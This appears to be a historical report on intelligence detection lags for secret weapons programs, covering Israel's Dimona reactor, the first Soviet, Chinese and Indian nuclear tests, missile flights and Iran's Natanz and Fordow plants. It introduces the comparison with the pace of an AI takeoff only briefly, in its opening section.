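# How Long Governments Have Taken to Detect New Weapons and Technologies, and How That Compares with AI Takeoff

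## What a detection lag is and how to measure one

A detection lag is the time between when one party starts developing or achieves a new capability and when a government recognises it. A response lag is the time from that recognition until the government acts on it. Historians can now use declassified records to date both lags for many of the last century's weapons programs, including atomic bombs, missiles and germ warfare, and for some secret software since. The lags range from days to decades.

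Detection lags matter because governments lose options as a program advances. While a reactor is only a contract, a government can pressure the supplier. Once the reactor is running, it can ask for inspections, make threats, bomb the reactor or accept it, and any of these is likely to be worse for it than pressuring the supplier would have been. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, a comparison of how Cold War intelligence agencies judged Israel's nuclear program, also notes that early detection widens the range of countermeasures.

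Artificial intelligence has again raised the question of how quickly governments detect new technologies. An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasted one year and governments usually needed three years to recognise a secret program, they would find out only after the takeoff had ended. But this comparison is only as reliable as the three-year figure, which depends heavily on the date from which one measures.

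### Five dates and four lags

The program start is the date of the decision or order that began the program. The capability date is the day the weapon or technology first worked, for instance a first test, first production or a first operational unit. The first signal is the date when the detecting government first held evidence that, read correctly, pointed to the program. Recognition comes when officials state, in a formal assessment or a briefing to senior leaders, that the program or capability exists. The response is the first decision to commit money, force, sanctions or diplomatic pressure because of the program or capability.

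Four subtractions follow:

- program lag = recognition − program start
- capability lag = recognition − capability date
- processing lag = recognition − first signal
- response lag = response − recognition

The program lag is how long the program stayed secret. The capability lag is negative when a government finds the factory before the factory has made anything, which is the result a government should hope for. The processing lag is the part of the delay during which some government office already had the evidence. Better reading of that evidence could have removed this lag without any new spy planes.

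Governments collect evidence in several ways. They take pictures from the ground, from aircraft and, since about 1960, from satellites (imagery). They intercept messages and radio emissions, including the data a missile transmits in flight (signals). They talk to agents, defectors and travellers (human sources). They track purchases, since few programs can make all their own pumps and chemicals. They also take environmental samples of air, soil or water, which is how American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. All these methods depend on a signature, an outward trace that a program cannot easily avoid leaving. Some signatures are much stronger than others. An above-ground nuclear test inevitably produces fallout, but a laboratory that grows germs for war may look much like one that makes vaccines.

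### The reactor at Dimona

The United States took years to recognise Israel's reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, even though it left several kinds of traces. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) collects and annotates the declassified American records, which let readers reconstruct the discovery almost to the day.

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, newly back in office as Israel's prime minister and minister of defence, ordered a secret study of whether the country could build the nuclear infrastructure for making explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the director general of the Defence Ministry, who thought Israel should buy as complete a package as it could from abroad. France agreed in 1956 to sell a small research reactor. After the Suez campaign that autumn, the plan grew into a large plutonium-producing reactor on the scale of the French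 one at Marcoule, and Peres signed the deal in October 1957 (Cohen and Burr give both the 3rd and the 30th as the date). *Dimona Revealed*, from the National Security Archive, dates the start of excavation to early 1958. In February 1959 Norway agreed to supply 20 tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Israel also had a small American reactor at Soreq, received under Washington's "Atoms for Peace" program of civilian nuclear aid, which served as a decoy of sorts.

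In late July 1960 an employee of the American company that had installed the Soreq reactor told diplomats in Tel Aviv that French personnel had been building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba for about two years. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. The embassy's report to Washington on 2 August is the earliest explicit reference to Dimona in any American document released so far.

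Four months passed between that remark and recognition. The report took some weeks to reach the nuclear specialists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Atomic Energy Commission. The CIA drew up technical questions, which the State Department sent out on 19 October with only a "routine" priority. Military attachés photographed the site. In Paris, a member of the French atomic energy commission denied that his organisation was helping to build a power reactor. This was technically true, because Dimona was not a power reactor. Then Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, visited Israel as a guest of its atomic energy commission. On 1 December he told officials in Washington that the Israelis were building something far beyond a training reactor, and that it could produce weapons-grade plutonium.

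The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which pooled the agencies' nuclear intelligence, issued a written report the next day, 2 December. According to Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, the committee reported both a large reactor near Beersheba and a plant for separating plutonium from its spent fuel. On 8 December the intelligence community agreed in a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement on a single urgent question, that producing plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed President Eisenhower and the National Security Council that day and passed round photographs.

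Analysts could recognize a reactor site without knowing what kind of reactor it held. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site*, an intelligence report of 9 December 1960, shows how much still depended on interpreting a few pictures. Analysts could see two construction areas about 1,500 feet apart, one of which contained a tall cylinder. If the cylinder was an unfinished exhaust stack, that area probably held an air-cooled production reactor that might start up by mid-1961. If it was a water tank, they expected a different reactor, with a later start, under the dome in the other area. They thought the most likely yield was about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year. Their best argument that this was more than a research reactor was that the power lines into the site looked too big for one.

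### The signals that Washington missed

On 13 December the board that oversaw American intelligence ordered an inquiry into why nobody had recognised the project sooner. The resulting report, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Post-Mortem on SNIE 100-8-60*, is dated 31 January 1961. According to a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, some parts of the intelligence community had held information that could have alerted them "as early as April 1958".

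That month an embassy official had asked David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, about a press report of nuclear cooperation with France. Bergmann played the cooperation down, but at the end of their conversation he mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor. American analysts took him to mean Soreq. The embassy's despatch was filed under general research and development instead of nuclear energy, where a specialist would have looked.

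In mid-1959 a report about the site in the Negev arrived through what the committee called special intelligence sources. Analysts discounted it because other information in the same item was demonstrably false. In June 1959 Norway's foreign ministry told an Atomic Energy Commission official about the heavy-water sale, but not the quantity. An American diplomat in Oslo forwarded the record of the conversation to the State Department, where it stayed with mid-level officials. The department's leaders and the CIA did not see it until December 1960, although the CIA had by then learned of the sale another way. This slip seems particularly serious because the Soreq reactor used ordinary water, so a purchase of heavy water pointed to some other reactor.

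Other chances to detect the reactor came outside intelligence channels. In August 1960 Captain Kittredge, the naval attaché in Tel Aviv, wrote to the Israelis for permission to visit the reactor near Beit Eshel. He had heard that there was a reactor southwest of Beersheba, and Beit Eshel was the nearest town in that direction on his map. The reactor was actually southeast of Beersheba, so the Israelis could truthfully reply that Beit Eshel had none. The embassy's former deputy chief recalled the episode in a memorandum that Common Dreams (2023) reproduced. A month later the American ambassador asked about a large construction site during a helicopter tour, and his Israeli host improvised, telling him it was a textile plant. Meanwhile, JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor Is Kept No Secret* reports that bus drivers were asking for directions to the reactor in a Beersheba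 restaurant and that the French technicians had their own school in the town. That account should be discounted somewhat, because it appeared after the story broke, when Israel had an interest in making the secrecy look slight.

The committee blamed the delay on poor sharing and follow-up, not on a lack of evidence. It judged that interpreting the available information properly might have exposed the project at least a year earlier. John Hadden, later the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv, believed that colleagues sympathetic to Israel had held information back. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, recalled that U-2 spy planes had photographed the excavations in 1958 and that analysts had judged the site "probably" nuclear. He said the centre's director had shown the pictures to Eisenhower, who did not react.

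A briefing to the president counts as recognition, so if Brugioni's story is true, the United States recognised Dimona in 1958, within months of the first digging, and then chose to do nothing for two years. The processing lag would shrink to almost nothing, and the response lag would grow by the same amount. Cohen and Burr find such accounts interesting but want government records to back them. None has come out, so for now December 1960 is the better date for recognition.

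### Eisenhower's response

On 9 December, a week after the committee's report, Secretary of State Christian Herter called in the Israeli ambassador, showed him photographs and asked for an explanation. He told a French diplomat the same day that the reactor was at least ten times as large as Israel claimed. Officials expressed more anger in private than they did to Israel, and one wrote that the Israelis had "inexcusably duped us".

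Washington did very little in response. Eisenhower met his senior advisers on 19 December, agreed that Israel should accept international inspection, and left the matter to the State Department. Washington considered withholding economic aid but apparently never did. An interagency board had agreed to delay a loan to Israel, but the Development Loan Fund authorised it anyway. At the end of the month the department sent its ambassador five questions for Ben-Gurion, including what Israel would do with the plutonium and whether it could state categorically that it had no plans for nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel* began its list of talking points by expressing gratification at the assurances so far. On 30 January 1961 Dean Rusk, Herter's successor, told President Kennedy in a memorandum that those assurances appeared satisfactory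 (Jewish Virtual Library, *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, 1961).

Eisenhower had only weeks left in office and faced crises in Laos and Berlin, and Israel had strong support in the United States. Kennedy pressed Israel harder: American scientists first visited Dimona in May 1961, and from 1963 Israel had to accept regular visits.

Cohen and Burr think that the late discovery may have saved the project. Had Washington known two years earlier, or perhaps even one, it could have pressed France and Norway while the work was still fragile. This is plausible, but the muted reaction in 1960 counts somewhat against it, since a government that did so little about a half-built reactor might also have done little about an excavation. Earlier discovery might still have made a difference, because in 1958 Eisenhower had more than two years left in office and the suppliers had delivered less.

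### One case, many lags

The table shows the lags for Dimona. The date of American recognition for the reactor is 2 December 1960, which appears in both the committee's report and Rusk's memorandum.

| Lag | From | To | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program lag | 1955, Ben-Gurion's order | 2 December 1960 | 5 to 6 years | Cohen and Burr |
| The same, from the French bargain | 3 or 30 October 1957 | 2 December 1960 | 3 years and 1 to 2 months | Cohen and Burr |
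| The same, from excavation | 1958, probably early in the year | 2 December 1960 | 2 to 3 years | Cohen and Burr; National Security Archive |
| Processing lag | 15 April 1958 (Bergmann) or 5 June 1959 (heavy water) | 2 December 1960 | 18 to 31 months | Cohen and Burr |
| The same, from the businessman's remark | Late July 1960 | 2 December 1960 | 4 months | Cohen and Burr |
| Response lag | 2 December 1960 | 9 December 1960 | 7 days | Jewish Virtual Library |

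American intelligence can truthfully be made to look quick, with a lag of four months, or hopeless, with a lag of more than five years. The official definition of a first signal rules out the four-month figure because earlier evidence was in hand, but it leaves some doubt about which piece of evidence to measure from. Cohen and Burr cannot tell whether Bergmann's remark was a hint about Dimona or an attempt to confuse his visitor, so a stricter reader would measure from the heavy water instead.

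The capability lag depends on which capability one means. Haaretz's *How a Standoff With the U.S. Almost Blew Up Israel's Nuclear Program* reports that the reactor was running by the time American inspectors came in January 1964, so the lag for the reactor is about minus three years. The lag for the bomb is positive. Cohen and Burr recount that Israel assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the June 1967 war. Only weeks earlier, an American team had inspected Dimona and reported that it had no plant for separating plutonium, although it had had one since 1965. In 1969 President Nixon reached a secret understanding with Israel that accepted its nuclear status. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes a 1974 American estimate that Israel "already has produced nuclear weapons". The capability lag for the bomb is therefore between two and seven years, depending on whether detection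 is dated to the 1969 understanding or the 1974 estimate.

A government can also detect something and later become unsure of it. The committee correctly reported the separation plant in December 1960. But in every known American intelligence document from then until the late 1960s, analysts treated the question of a separation plant as unsettled, according to *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024). Nobody has explained why the finding was lost.

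### Which dates count

Dimona suggests some rules for the cases that follow. A program starts with the earliest known order to pursue it, even if that order was only to study whether it was feasible. If counting from a later contract or groundbreaking gives a very different figure, the report gives both. A capability lag is always measured between the first working example of a capability and the recognition of that same capability, so the recognition of a reactor is compared with the reactor's first operation, and the recognition of a bomb with the first bomb.

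The first signal dates from when any part of the government holds it, even if the official who has it is junior or the information is misfiled. Recognition requires a formal assessment or a briefing to senior leaders, so a suspicion is not enough. For example, on 25 November 1960 Herter told the British ambassador of "unconfirmed reports" of a plutonium-producing reactor, but by this rule he had not yet recognised it. If a later assessment reverses an earlier one, the recognition date is still that of the earlier one, with the reversal noted.

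Each lag belongs to one named government, usually the one with the most reason to look. A government that took part in the program does not count as having detected it. In the Israeli case this excludes France, and it also excludes Britain for the heavy water, which British officials had shipped to Israel and decided not to tell Washington about. Governments looking at the same target can differ by decades. According to the Wilson Center, the West German intelligence service still had no proof of Israeli weapons in 1985, eighteen years after Israel first assembled them. This case is censored, meaning that only a minimum for the lag is known.

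A response begins with the first decision that commits something, however slight. Herter's request for an explanation is about as slight as a response can be, so the number of days should be reported with a description of the response.

When a date is uncertain, this report gives the lag as a range. If the record gives only a year, the range runs from the shortest to the longest lag that year allows, unless other evidence narrows it. If sources give conflicting dates, this report keeps both unless a document from the time settles the question. For example, the National Security Archive dates the summoning of the Israeli ambassador to 7 December 1960, but this report uses 9 December, the date in Rusk's memorandum, which was written less than two months after the event.

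## Nuclear explosions and missile flights: detection in days or weeks

American agencies have mostly detected nuclear explosions and long-range missile flights within hours to a few weeks, because both are hard to hide. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, sends a pressure wave through the atmosphere and, in the open air, leaves radioactive debris drifting downwind. A long-range missile is hard to miss for anyone with a radar or receiver in the right place. A half-built reactor is easier to disguise, and an Israeli official could show one to an ambassador and call it a textile plant. The agencies were much worse at predicting when a test would happen than at detecting it afterward.

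### What a nuclear test gives off

Analysts learn the most from airborne debris. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave dozens of radioactive isotopes, each of which decays at its own known rate. In the late 1940s the US Air Force caught this material on filter paper mounted on weather planes. Chemists at Tracerlab, a small Boston company, dissolved the paper and separated out isotopes of barium, cerium, zirconium and other elements. They then calculated a "radioactive birthday" for each one, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. The birthdays agree if the isotopes came from a bomb, which makes them all in the same instant, but not if they came from a reactor, which makes them over months.

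The calculation needs only two isotopes. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 12.8 days and zirconium-95 one of about 64 days, so the barium disappears faster. If the ratio of barium to zirconium was R₀ at the explosion, then after t days it is

R = R₀ × 2^(−t/12.8 + t/64)

After 12.8 days the ratio falls to about 57 per cent of R₀. A laboratory that knows R₀ from its own country's tests can measure R and solve for t, then check the answer against another pair of isotopes.

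Debris can also show how a bomb worked. Plutonium and uranium bombs leave different mixtures, and the amount of debris, combined with weather records, gives a rough estimate of the yield. After the fourth Soviet test, in August 1953, American physicists inferred from debris alone that the device had alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, that ordinary explosives had compressed it, and that it had only one stage. They considered it a boosted atomic bomb and a dead end as a design.

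However, debris arrives only when the wind brings it, and analysts must trace the winds backwards to guess its origin. Other signals are faster but reveal less about what exploded. Seismic waves cross a continent in minutes and can fix the place, time and size of an underground explosion, but analysts must distinguish the explosion from an earthquake, and a bomb set off high in the air barely registers. The pressure wave from an atmospheric burst can also give a place, time and yield, but it travels at about the speed of sound and takes four or five hours to cover 5,000 kilometres. A pulse of radio energy reaches receivers almost at once and gives the precise time of the explosion. After the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, following the test-ban treaty of 1963, aircraft had much less debris to collect and seismology mattered more.

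Few experts in the 1940s expected the debris method to work. In December 1947 a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, expressed "grave doubts" that anyone could detect a distant explosion. He thought the particles from a high burst would be too few and too small to catch. The following March Frederick Henriques, Tracerlab's chief scientist, worked out that the vaporised bomb would condense into larger particles. American tests at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, proved him right within weeks, when aircraft picked up fission products thousands of miles away. Seismic and acoustic instruments did poorly in the same trials. So in 1949 the network for detecting a Soviet bomb relied mainly on debris, the slowest of the signals.

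### The first Soviet test, day by day

The Air Force had been responsible for detecting foreign tests only since September 1947. Burr (2009), who collected the declassified records, says the Air Force's interim network began operating routinely in the spring of 1949, a few months before the Soviet test. Weather planes patrolled between Japan, Alaska and the North Pole. The Navy collected rainwater from clean aluminium roofs in Alaska and Washington, as its scientists Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford describe in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. Unusually radioactive samples set off alerts. By the end of August there had been 111, all from natural causes such as earthquakes and volcanoes.

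The Soviet Union exploded its bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, at seven in the morning on 29 August 1949. It made no announcement, and Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans had a system for detecting tests.

On Saturday 3 September a weather plane landed in Alaska after a routine flight from Japan. One of its filter papers, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts per minute. The threshold for an alert was 50, so the reading triggered alert 112. Northrup and Rock write in an insiders' account that the threshold had been 100 until 1 August. Under the old threshold, the first paper would not have raised an alert, but a second paper from the same plane would have, at 153 counts per minute.

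The news reached Washington in the evening, at the start of a holiday weekend. The filter paper took three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in California. Staff spent Sunday and Monday plotting measurements from Alaska and sending up more planes. The readings looked more and more like fresh fission products, but staff found it hard to believe that they came from a Soviet bomb, because a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for one. By 16 September, 92 special flights had brought back more than 500 radioactive samples.

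On 9 September, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, gave President Truman a short memo, *Report of Surveilance* (1949). It listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, or waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. A volcano in the north Japanese islands had erupted on 2 September. Hillenkoetter wrote that there was "no confirmation" of a man-made explosion and asked that the report be handled with great caution.

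The cloud kept moving east. The Navy's air monitor in Washington detected it on 10 September, and Navy chemists sampled the next rain there on 13 September. American officials warned London that radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and the British sent up special flights. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September. By that date, a senior scientist at the Atomic Energy Commission recalled, 95 per cent of the experts working on the data believed the radioactivity came from a bomb.

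Meanwhile, on 12 September, a Pentagon study panel that had been reviewing the detection program since the spring recommended cutting the program's budget below what the Air Force had already committed. Four days later the Pentagon's research board ordered spending to stop. The board's chairman reversed the order once he heard what the program was working on.

The laboratory findings were ready by 19 September. That day Doyle Northrup, the technical director of the Air Force's detection office, sent his superiors a memorandum on alert 112. The office had concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb with a uranium casing between 27 and 30 August. Tracerlab's estimate of the time was off by only an hour. On 20 September a panel under Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, endorsed the conclusion. According to *Invention & Technology*, Truman heard the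 news the same day, but Lynch (2019), in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*, gives the date as the 21st.

On 23 September officials were still discussing whether to wait a few days for more chemical analysis when they were warned by telephone that a rumour of the test was about to reach the press. Truman's announcement was released immediately. In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he said only that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks", without explaining how he knew.

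Hillenkoetter's memo does not count as recognition because it listed an explosion as only one of four possibilities. Recognition came between 19 September, when the detection office wrote up its findings, and 21 September, the later of the two dates given for Truman's briefing. The capability lag was therefore 21 to 23 days. The wind and the flight schedule account for the first five days, and the processing lag accounts for the other 16 to 18.

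Acoustic instruments recorded the explosion on the day it happened, but nobody noticed at the time. Once analysts had estimated the rough date from the debris, they searched the records again and found weak signals at two stations, which gave the place, the time and a yield of about 20 kilotons. A strict reader could therefore start the processing lag on 29 August, though that seems harsh because the signals would probably have looked like noise without a date to search around.

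The Soviet program, unlike the test, was no surprise. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), by the CIA historian Steury, dates Stalin's decision to push for a bomb to 1945. On 31 October 1946, American analysts first estimated when the program might succeed, a lag of 10 to 22 months from Stalin's decision.

### Why the forecast was four years out

To forecast a nuclear test, rather than detect one that has happened, analysts have to work out how far a hidden program has got. They were badly wrong about the first Soviet test, in 1949. Steury writes that their projections became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 they expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable.

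The main error was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, so analysts assumed a slow program. They also had good evidence to the contrary. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore. The shipments implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month, far more than the known reserves could support. The analysts kept their estimate of the reserves and concluded that the program must be going badly.

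The CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953 on 20 September 1949, three days before Truman's announcement and on the same day that Bush's panel endorsed the finding that a bomb had exploded. Steury gives 24 August as the last repetition, but Burr's date is more reliable because he identifies the later paper by number and date. Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the error was "a few months". He understated it by measuring from the earliest possible date rather than the one his analysts had called most probable.

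The bad forecast did little harm to detection. It made a few people doubt their own measurements over a weekend, but the planes were already flying and the samples went to the laboratory anyway.

### China, 1964

The US government warned the world about the first Chinese test, but its own analysts had not expected it so soon. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) dates the main decisions by China's leaders to start a program to no later than April 1956, after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1955. The CIA was writing about a Chinese weapons program by 25 January 1960, so if the decisions date from 1955 or early 1956, the lag in detecting the program was at most about five years. After that, analysts were mainly uncertain about when China would test. In 1961 the Air Force thought a test might come that year, while the joint estimate of December 1960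 had pointed to 1963.

In early August 1964 a satellite photographed the test site at Lop Nor, in western China. In the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, analysts judged that the site could be ready in about two months, which was almost exactly right. But they knew of only one Chinese reactor that could make plutonium. They thought it had started up in late 1963 at the earliest and would need at least another 18 months to yield a bomb. They admitted it was odd to prepare a test site with nothing to test, and concluded that the explosion would probably come after the end of the year.

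On 11 September the Soviet ambassador told an American counterpart that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts still disagreed, but Rusk, the secretary of state, told the press on 29 September that an explosion "might occur in the near future". He had reasons to speak regardless of the estimate, because the State Department wanted to soften the effect on Asian opinion and CBS had just reported that a test was coming (Burr and Richelson 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). China tested on 16 October, 17 days after Rusk's statement.

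By the time China tested its first nuclear device in 1964, the United States no longer relied only on filter papers. Seven acoustic stations detected the explosion, as did 11 of the 13 stations listening for the radio pulse, according to a history by the Air Force Technical Applications Center. The acoustic network gave the first alert, and aircraft collected debris near Japan a day later. In his *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (1964), read to reporters early on the afternoon of the test, President Johnson said that American instruments had confirmed that a test took place at about 3 a.m. Washington time. The capability lag was about ten hours, compared with three weeks in 1949. China had already announced the test, but the stations detected it independently.

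Identifying the bomb's fissile material took longer. The debris showed uranium-235 and no sign of the expected plutonium, which the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission reported to the cabinet as a surprise on 20 October. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that the August estimate had described as incomplete. Johnson had told reporters that the explosion was "no surprise", but the government had expected only a test, not its date or the use of uranium.

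### India, 1974 and 1998

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and announced it the same day. American intelligence had given no warning of the test. The Americans had had better evidence two years earlier, when secret sources repeatedly reported in late 1971 and early 1972 that a test was coming. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat told American officials that India had decided to go ahead with a test in the Rajasthan desert. They discounted this because it was not his ministry's official view. An American estimate that August put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even".

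The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) draws on the intelligence community's own post-mortem, which found that reporting on India's nuclear program fell off during the 20 months before the test. Analysts in different agencies each assumed that someone else was looking for hard evidence. Nobody senior was pressing them, because the White House cared more about Vietnam, Moscow and Beijing. Five months before the explosion, the embassy in New Delhi rated an early test less likely than in previous years. The post-mortem also criticised analysts for not sending requests to the centre that interpreted satellite photographs, according to a summary in the University of Maryland Digital Archive.

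According to the post-mortem, the August estimate should have put the odds at 60–40 in favour of a decision to test, which would hardly have counted as a warning either. A State Department note of January 1972 was more useful. It pointed out that India could prepare an underground test in an abandoned mine and that, because the United States was putting so little effort into looking, concealment "may well succeed".

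India conducted nuclear tests again on 11 May 1998, and its prime minister announced them within hours. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, counts both the 1974 and 1998 tests as failures to warn, although American agencies had followed India's nuclear work since the 1950s.

These Indian lags are short partly because India wanted the world to know. They measure the time until the public knew, and American instruments might have taken longer if India had kept quiet. Of the four cases, only the Soviet test of 1949 shows how well the system worked when a government stayed silent.

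| Test | Latest American forecast | Recognition | Capability lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable | 19 to 21 September 1949 | 21 to 23 days | Burr; Lynch |
| China, 16 October 1964 | Probably after the end of 1964 | 16 October 1964 | About 10 hours | CIA; Johnson |
| India, 18 May 1974 | Early test less likely than before | 18 May 1974, on India's announcement | Under a day | National Security Archive; Indian announcement |
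| India, 11 May 1998 | No warning | 11 May 1998, on India's announcement | Under a day | Richelson; Indian announcement |

### Missile flights

A missile leaves no debris cloud to collect, so governments have to observe it while it flies or soon after. Radar tracks its position and speed, from which analysts can work out its range and where it will land. But because the Earth is curved, a radar 1,100 kilometres from the launch pad cannot detect a missile until it has climbed about 100 kilometres, so only nearby radars can track the early part of the flight. Bouncing radio signals between the ground and the upper atmosphere was one way around this limit. Time described a Navy project that used this method, Project Tepee, as sensitive enough to track Soviet rockets from inside the United States.

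A test missile transmits data in flight, called telemetry, that includes readings such as acceleration and engine pressure. An eavesdropper who can decode the telemetry can estimate the missile's thrust and weight, and from these how large a warhead it could carry. Encryption can prevent this. Since the 1970s, satellites have also detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust within moments of launch, but the exhaust looks much the same whether the rocket carries a weapon or a satellite.

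The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, made its first successful long-range flight on 21 August 1957, from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula. The Soviet news agency TASS announced it on 26 August. The lag to public knowledge was five days, but the Soviet government chose the date of the announcement, and a claim about a missile is harder to check than one about a nuclear explosion. The United States could have recognized the capability before the announcement, from radar or intercepted signals, or some time after it. It can hardly have done so later than 4 October, when a rocket of the same family put Sputnik into orbit. If so, the official capability lag was at most 44 days.

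The gap between official and public knowledge was much longer for China's glide vehicle. On 27 July 2021, the date given in the Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military, China launched a rocket that carried a hypersonic glider most of the way round the world. Such a glider can steer on its way down and approach from a direction that American missile-warning radars cover poorly. Neither the American nor the Chinese government said anything in public before the Financial Times broke the story on 16 October, 81 days after the flight. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the test on 27 October. China's foreign ministry said the country had tested a reusable spacecraft.

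The Financial Times learned of the test from people familiar with American intelligence, so officials had recognised it before the article was published, and the official capability lag was under 81 days. The lag may have been only hours if analysts followed the glider all the way down, or some weeks if they at first took the flight for an ordinary space launch.

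## Hidden plants and missile sites: detection in weeks to years

Governments have usually needed months or years to recognise a secret nuclear plant, although the United States recognised the Soviet missiles in Cuba about five weeks after the first ones arrived. A building site, unlike a nuclear explosion, can have many innocent explanations, so a government can hold photographs of a plant for years before it learns what the plant is for.

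### How plants and missile sites become visible

Construction is the easiest stage to photograph. Builders clear ground, cut roads, heap up earth and leave steel and cement in the open. Once the roof is on, the visible signs depend on what the building does. A reactor produces a lot of heat, so it needs cooling towers or a supply of water, and one that generates electricity also needs power lines. A centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of tall cylinders, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Such a plant is harder to identify because the cylinders use little power and fit in an ordinary factory hall or a tunnel.

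Analysts have a few ways of guessing what is inside a building. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, mentions looking for roofs where snow does not build up in winter, which suggests heat below. Radiation is little help because detectors can pick up bomb material only within about 100 metres, even when it is unshielded, according to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. A house-sized building could hold hundreds of weapons, so the main problem is knowing where to look.

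Intelligence agencies can also find clues in a country's purchases. A country that wants centrifuges needs very strong steel or aluminium for the rotors, along with ring magnets, frequency converters, special bearings and vacuum equipment. Few other customers want all of these. An agency can often work out from such orders what a country is building, but seldom where. It usually needs photographs as well, which can show the location of a site but seldom its purpose.

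Missile deployments are easier to identify because armies tend to lay out launchers, fuel trucks and shelters in the same pattern at every site. An analyst who has studied one site can recognise others.

### Natanz

Iran built its main enrichment plant at Natanz, in the centre of the country, with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Most of the plant was underground, so Iran had to dig two enormous pits that satellites could see. Construction began in 2000 or 2001, according to published accounts.

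The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, usually gets the credit for exposing the plant, at a press conference in August 2002. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, disputes this. Lewis relies on Mark Hibbs, a trade reporter, who wrote in December 2002 that satellite pictures and purchasing records had been making American analysts more suspicious of the site for about a year. The United States gave the site's coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, around mid-2002. Lewis (2007) places the press conference a few weeks after that briefing. The exiles also wrongly described the plant as a nuclear fuel factory. Outside researchers publicly identified it as a centrifuge plant only in December.

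No formal American assessment from the time is public, but officials must have recognised the site by about June 2002, when they briefed the IAEA. The program lag, measured from the start of construction, was therefore between six months and two and a half years, and the processing lag was about six months. Iran fed uranium gas into its first centrifuge at Natanz in June 2003, so the capability lag was about minus one year.

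Analysts may have been quick because they already knew what they were looking for. Lewis cites a claim by the journalist Ron Suskind that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner belonged to the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad. If Suskind is right, the Americans knew that Iran was a customer and only had to find where it was putting the centrifuges.

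### Fordow

After Natanz came under inspection, American officials expected Iran to build a second, secret plant. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), intelligence services spent several years looking for one. They found it at Fordow, near Qom, in tunnels under a Revolutionary Guard base. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for a bomb or two a year.

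Estimates of when work began have changed as new evidence has come out. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iran told the IAEA that it had assigned the site to enrichment and begun building the plant in the second half of 2007. Inspectors replied that commercial satellite pictures showed work starting in 2002, stopping in 2004 and resuming in 2006, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported.

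Brannan, in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, tried to work out from a series of images when construction began. He found no tunnel entrances in February 2000 and two covered ones in June 2004. The site looked much the same on 30 January 2006, but by 19 June 2007 large piles of building material lay beside the entrances. He concluded that work on the enrichment plant had begun between January 2006 and June 2007, probably in tunnels that Iran had dug for another purpose.

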